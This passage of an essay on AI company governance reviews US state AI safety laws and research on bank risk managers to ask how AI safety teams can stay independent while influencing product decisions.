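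The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less, because they could violate a firm threshold but could almost never violate a commitment to weigh the risks carefully. Companies may also revise their frameworks, provided they publish the new version with an explanation.

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who complained about the chatbot that finds strangers' addresses would probably need to rely on other protections.

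New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 summary by The Paypers. California allows 15 days. The 72-hour deadline gives safety staff a good reason to insist on quick answers from a product team that would rather take longer to investigate.

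An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month that it was the first state law to do so. The audits could help safety staff a great deal if auditors interview those staff and compare their advice with what the company did, but will help much less if auditors only confirm that each review took place.

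None of these rules gives a safety team the power to stop a release or obliges a company to take its advice. They also don't protect a team from being reorganised, or give its members the general protection against dismissal for doing their jobs that the GDPR gives data protection officers. A company could publish its framework, fund its safety staff, report every incident on time and cooperate with auditors, and still release a model over the safety team's written objection.

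## Bank risk managers and auditors: does helping the business cost independence?

Large banks already have much of what the EU's code asks of AI companies, including senior risk officers and board committees that oversee them. Like safety teams, bank risk managers must choose between staying apart from the business and working closely enough with it to be heard. Several researchers have studied that choice, and others have measured whether banks with strong risk managers get into less trouble.

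### Three lines of defence

Regulators and consultants usually recommend an arrangement known as the three lines of defence.

1. **Business units** own the risks they take. A lending department that makes a bad loan is responsible for having made it.
2. **The risk function** sets policy, advises the business units and oversees them.
3. **Internal audit** checks whether the business units and the risk function are both doing their jobs.

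At an AI company, the product team would have to test how often its own chatbot can find addresses from holiday photographs. The safety team would set the acceptable limit and check the product team's results. An auditor would then assess whether the safety team's check would have caught the problem. Companies such as OpenAI have begun to use outside assessors for part of the auditor's job.

In *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, Power, Ashby and Palermo found no clear evidence to support this model. They spent 18 months studying British banks and insurers and met more than 60 people, mostly senior risk managers, at 16 organisations. Few of them used the model in its pure form. A parliamentary commission had also found that HBOS, a British bank that failed in the financial crisis, had a central risk function and apparently strong risk governance, but these did nothing to prevent its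 collapse. At one insurer, people had raised concerns about offshore business before the company's own crisis, but others overrode them.

Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, describe the same pattern in the many man-made disasters they have studied. Decision makers repeatedly had early warnings, and the harder problem was getting anyone to act on them. This strengthens the case for a veto. But they also describe the warnings as ambiguous and inconclusive, so many of the people who ignored them may have done so in good faith. After a disaster, investigators also know which warning to look for, and the same files may contain many equally worrying memos about things that never happened.

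One of their examples is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's unmanned space missions. It lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, one because engineers used feet and pounds where NASA required metric units. The laboratory then made Gentry Lee, a veteran engineer, its chief system engineer and in effect its chief risk officer. Lee asked each project to write down everything that could go wrong and to plan for each item. He presented this as a way to make bold missions succeed, because many managers at NASA thought of risk management as the "business prevention department". Lee believed he would never have got the authority or the money without the failures.

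### Tools that managers wanted

*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) reports a five-year study of risk managers at two UK banks. Earlier research had explained such experts' influence mainly by their place in the organisation and their personal connections. Hall and colleagues drew attention to toolmaking, their term for adopting tools, using them and altering them as needs change. They describe experts as competing in a kind of internal market, where many departments offer information and decision makers have time for only some of it.

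The same researchers had earlier written for managers about two British banks, which *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) calls Saxon and Anglo. The two banks' risk groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while few people outside Anglo's specialist areas noticed its group. Saxon's risk managers were good at four things.

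- They looked for important issues, inside and outside the bank, to which they could apply their expertise.
- They built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that spread this expertise.
- They used business managers' insights in the tools but kept control of the design.
- They made sure that everyone could understand the results.

Suppose a risk manager prepares a one-page report on what would happen to the bank's mortgages if house prices fell by 20 percent. The head of lending asks for the figures by region, gets them in the next edition and starts to use the report in planning. A year later, planning meetings begin with it. The risk manager now has a lot of influence over which dangers the lenders think about, though no one ordered them to listen.

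The third item on the list fits strategic contingencies theory, since Saxon's group accepted other people's ideas while keeping control of the tool. The example also shows the limit of this kind of influence. The head of lending asked about house prices by region because that helps with planning, but nobody in lending has a reason to ask for a page on whether the bank should be in the mortgage business.

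Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, found a sharper version of this trade-off. She compared two banks in detail, using the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and conducted 53 more interviews with risk staff at five others. Fraser Bank's risk managers enthusiastically measured one kind of risk after another and combined the results into a single figure called economic capital, an estimate of the most the bank was likely to lose. At a 99 percent level over one year, losses should exceed this figure about once in a hundred years. Nobody else had this skill, which helped make the risk managers a distinct and independent group, but they had little to contribute on large strategic uncertainties that nobody could measure.

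Goethebank's risk managers measured less and relied more on experience, intuition and imagined scenarios. They seem to have deliberately left the boundary between themselves and the business blurred so that they could influence its decisions. They gave up some of their separateness and some of the mystique of difficult mathematics to take part in the most important discussions.

AI safety teams face a similar choice. A team that reports only test scores can defend its findings and stay independent of the business, but no test yet measures some of the worst possibilities. OpenAI's testers felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off but had no score to support this, and the company launched it.

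### Partner or adviser

Power and colleagues studied how risk managers in British finance balanced helping the business against staying independent after the 2008 financial crisis. One chief risk officer asked, "Am I the policeman, am I the friend, am I a critique?" Some tension with the business is healthy, since a friendly risk manager can end up "in bed with the business" and one who never annoys anyone probably isn't challenging much. But the business shuts out risk managers who are aggressive.

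Nearly everyone wanted to be some sort of partner to the business. Power and colleagues divide the approaches into two kinds. The people they call partnership builders moved closer to the business themselves. They joined committees that officially had nothing to do with risk, built trust slowly and worked through projects already under way. A manager at one insurer had little money or time to change the company's attitude to risk, so she found out who was redesigning pay and who was running staff training, and got involved in both.

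The group they call partnering overseers tried to bring the business closer to risk management. One bank set up a risk academy for staff outside the risk function and wanted everyone to feel like its chief risk officer. The insurer mentioned above had earlier taken this approach too. It ran formal training, set minimum standards and made many people's bonuses depend on delivering its risk management plan. Tying bonuses to the plan is worth copying because it gives the business a stake in safety. Much of the worry about independence is that safety staff will have a stake in the business.

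Another bank tried to get both closeness to the business and distance from it by splitting risk management between two teams. Its existing risk managers continued to handle daily business, and a small new oversight team reported directly to the board. Unlike the ordinary risk managers, the new team could make a "deep dive" into any part of the bank, and it didn't depend on the business's goodwill to do its work. Its members still needed to know the business well, and the bank had trouble persuading the regulator that it should have two chief risk officers.

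At one bank the risk function could also block new products, which caused friction. Power and colleagues point out that both sides were making subjective estimates, and that the risk function's were more pessimistic about the likely risks and returns. Even with a veto, a risk function in that situation still needs to persuade people, because otherwise the business will think the more pessimistic side won only by rank.

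The study can't establish which approach keeps a bank safer. Most interviewees were risk managers, who naturally think well of trusted advisers, and the researchers did not compare later losses under each approach. The researchers thought the informal approach might last longer because it becomes part of ordinary work, but that it depends on a fragile network of relationships. Formal programmes are quicker to set up but can fade if nobody keeps pushing them. This matches what happened to several of the mandates and friendly arrangements at technology companies.

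### Do banks with powerful risk managers take less risk?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tried to measure whether the standing of risk managers makes a difference. They studied 72 American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78 percent of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. For each company in each year, they built a risk management index from six facts.

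1. Does the company have a chief risk officer or someone equivalent?
2. Is that person an executive officer?
3. Is that person among the five highest-paid executives?
4. How large is the person's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay?
5. Does at least one independent director on the board's risk committee have experience in banking and finance?
6. Does that committee meet more often than the average one?

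They combined the six with a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, which gives most weight to the facts that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they didn't have to decide whether, say, pay matters more than meetings. Some of the pay figures are guesses, because companies have to publish pay only for their top five executives. When the risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth executive.

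The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days, or about a dozen days a year. The average fall on those days was 4.7 percent.

Companies with a higher index one year had lower tail risk the next. An index one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between companies, was associated with tail risk about 5 percent lower, which would reduce an average fall of 4.7 percent to about 4.4 percent. Comparing each company with itself over time gave a difference of 13 percent, which would reduce the fall to about 4.1 percent. These reductions are modest, but they can matter because a few days of heavy losses can cause a bank to fail.

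Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was about 11 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. They seemed at first to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted better for company size.

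### Careful banks and careful risk managers

A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer would look effective without having changed anything. But a bank that plans to take large risks also has a good reason to hire a strong risk officer, which would make the officer look less effective.

Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether the banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 then strengthened their risk management most. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following decade and did not improve them any faster than other banks did. This suggests that a lasting attitude to risk shapes both a bank's behaviour and its choice of risk officer. Lachman similarly found that the best predictor of a department's power was the power it already had.

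Comparing each company with itself over time accounts for an attitude to risk that never changes, but not for a bank that becomes more cautious and, in the same year, promotes its risk officer and sells its riskiest assets. The researchers therefore needed something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without otherwise affecting its risk. They used the average change in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other companies of similar size, because a bank whose peers had all promoted their risk officers would probably have done so too, whatever its own appetite for risk. Using only the part of each bank's index that its peers' changes predicted, they found the same pattern.

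This evidence is good but not conclusive. A 1999 law had let banks enter new lines of business, and banks of the same size might have responded in similar ways that also affected their later risk. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the officer's standing from that of the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with the risk officer's relative pay. When they compared each company with itself over time, neither factor had a clear effect by itself. It therefore seems unwise to rely on a grand title alone to make a head of safety effective. The people above that person also have to understand safety and meet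 often enough to hear about it.

### When risk officers encouraged risk

A much less reassuring study, led by the sociologist Kim Pernell, examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, it found that banks with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the riskiest derivatives, but no more of the safer, more traditional kinds. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays.)

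Pernell's explanation begins in the booming economy of the 1990s, when risk managers were losing power because few people feared a disaster. They responded by presenting themselves as people who could help a bank make money. They offered to maximise risk-adjusted returns (the profit a bank makes for the risk it takes) rather than keep risk low.

Suppose one investment is expected to earn $4 million with $2 million at risk, and another is expected to earn $9 million with $4 million at risk. The expected return per dollar at risk is $2 for the first and $2.25 for the second. A risk officer who wants to keep risk down will choose the first, but one who wants the best risk-adjusted return will choose the second, which puts twice as much money at risk.

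*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), a paper on the same research, adds an explanation based on moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel free to be less careful afterwards. Once a bank had appointed a chief risk officer, other managers may have felt that somebody else was taking care of risk. A chief risk officer told Power and colleagues something very similar about local risk champions, saying that people in the business often reacted by thinking they could relax.

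This finding has the same weakness as the more encouraging one. A bank that intended to expand its derivatives business might well have appointed a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at companies that traded more derivatives. Both studies may also be right. Every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer by 2008, so by then their index mostly measured differences in the officers' standing. Perhaps banks that appointed risk officers took on more derivatives, and the banks with stronger officers and more attentive boards then managed those derivatives better.

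If Pernell is right, being useful to the business can change what experts believe their job is. The risk managers had come to think that derivatives were a good idea, so they weren't hiding their real opinion to keep their access. A safety team's beliefs could change in the same way if it started to measure its success by the number of launches it made possible, even if nobody on the team felt any pressure to stay quiet.

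### Four ways to lose independence

Helping the business might also damage a team's independence in four better-known ways. Its members may end up judging their own work, depending on the business for money, hoping for a job there, or raising only the issues the business wants to hear about. These problems are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

Accounting researchers have run experiments on how auditors' judgment is affected by career hopes and by having helped design the system under review. They usually ask auditors to judge a written case, and the results have been mixed. Even a clear result should be applied to AI companies with some caution, because an auditor who reads for an hour about a system they supposedly helped design has much less invested in it than an engineer who has spent a year building one.

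The risk of bias in reviewing one's own work applies very directly to AI companies. European law forbids the worst cases of this for data protection officers, and in banking, internal audit is supposed to provide an independent check. An AI company could get a similar check on many of its safeguards by asking someone other than the builder to attack them and counting how often the attacks succeed. Because other people can repeat that test, the builder's bias does less harm there than in deciding whether a safeguard addresses the right problem. That decision depends on judgement, and the builder has already made it once.

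**Dependence on the client's money.** The standard example is an accounting firm that audits a company and also hopes to sell it advice. An AI company has a similar problem if product teams pay for the safety team's work out of their own budgets, because a product team that dislikes a finding can then spend the money elsewhere. The evidence from banks is only indirect. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks that paid their risk officers more relative to the chief executive had higher profits during the crisis, so good pay evidently doesn't make a risk officer useless. But their measure of pay left out shares and options. Many people at AI companies hold shares in their employer, so a safety researcher may lose money from a delayed launch even if the safety team is funded centrally. Paying safety staff more in cash would reduce this conflict, although a company that pays everyone else in shares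 might find it hard to recruit them that way.

**Career hopes.** Some companies use internal audit as a step towards a management job, which gives an auditor a reason not to offend a future boss. A safety researcher who hopes to work on the company's next big model could have the same reason. But moving between the two kinds of work has advantages. Power and colleagues also visited an airline where several of the safety staff had been pilots, and some still flew, which gave them the knowledge to interpret safety data and take part in business decisions. The direction of the move probably matters, because a former product engineer brings useful knowledge to a safety team, while a safety researcher who wants a product job next year has a reason not to offend the product team. Well-known AI researchers may be less exposed to this pressure than most auditors are, because other companies would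 hire them, but a junior researcher with one specialised skill and a visa that depends on the job is in a weaker position.

**Raising only what is welcome.** Risk managers can hold back unwelcome concerns even when nobody has a conflict of interest. One risk manager interviewed by Power and colleagues had two hours with the bank's top executives every month, but had cancelled the previous month's meeting because there was nothing important enough to discuss. The risk manager wanted to keep the executives' trust by never wasting their time. Other risk managers avoided the word "risk" when they talked to the business, and at one bank the chief risk officer had to add something of value to be invited to the big decisions.

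Each of these choices is sensible, and an adviser who brings every worry to the chief executive will soon lose access. But if early warnings are usually ambiguous, as Kaplan and Mikes found, advisers who speak up only when something is clearly important will hold back many important warnings. AI ethics staff did much the same when they narrowed their requests before anyone had refused them. This may be the most serious of the four dangers for an AI safety team, because many of the risks it studies are still uncertain, and separate budgets and reporting lines do little to prevent it.

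It is also the hardest to study, since a concern that nobody raises leaves no record. A company could create one with little effort. Before each major launch review, every member of the safety team would send their three greatest concerns to someone outside the team, such as a member of the board's safety committee. That person would later compare the lists with what the team actually told the product team and the chief executive. A few missing items would be normal, because colleagues talk each other out of bad ideas. If the missing items were nearly always the ones that would be expensive to address, the board would have evidence of self-censorship that it could not get from the launch review or the safety team's own report.
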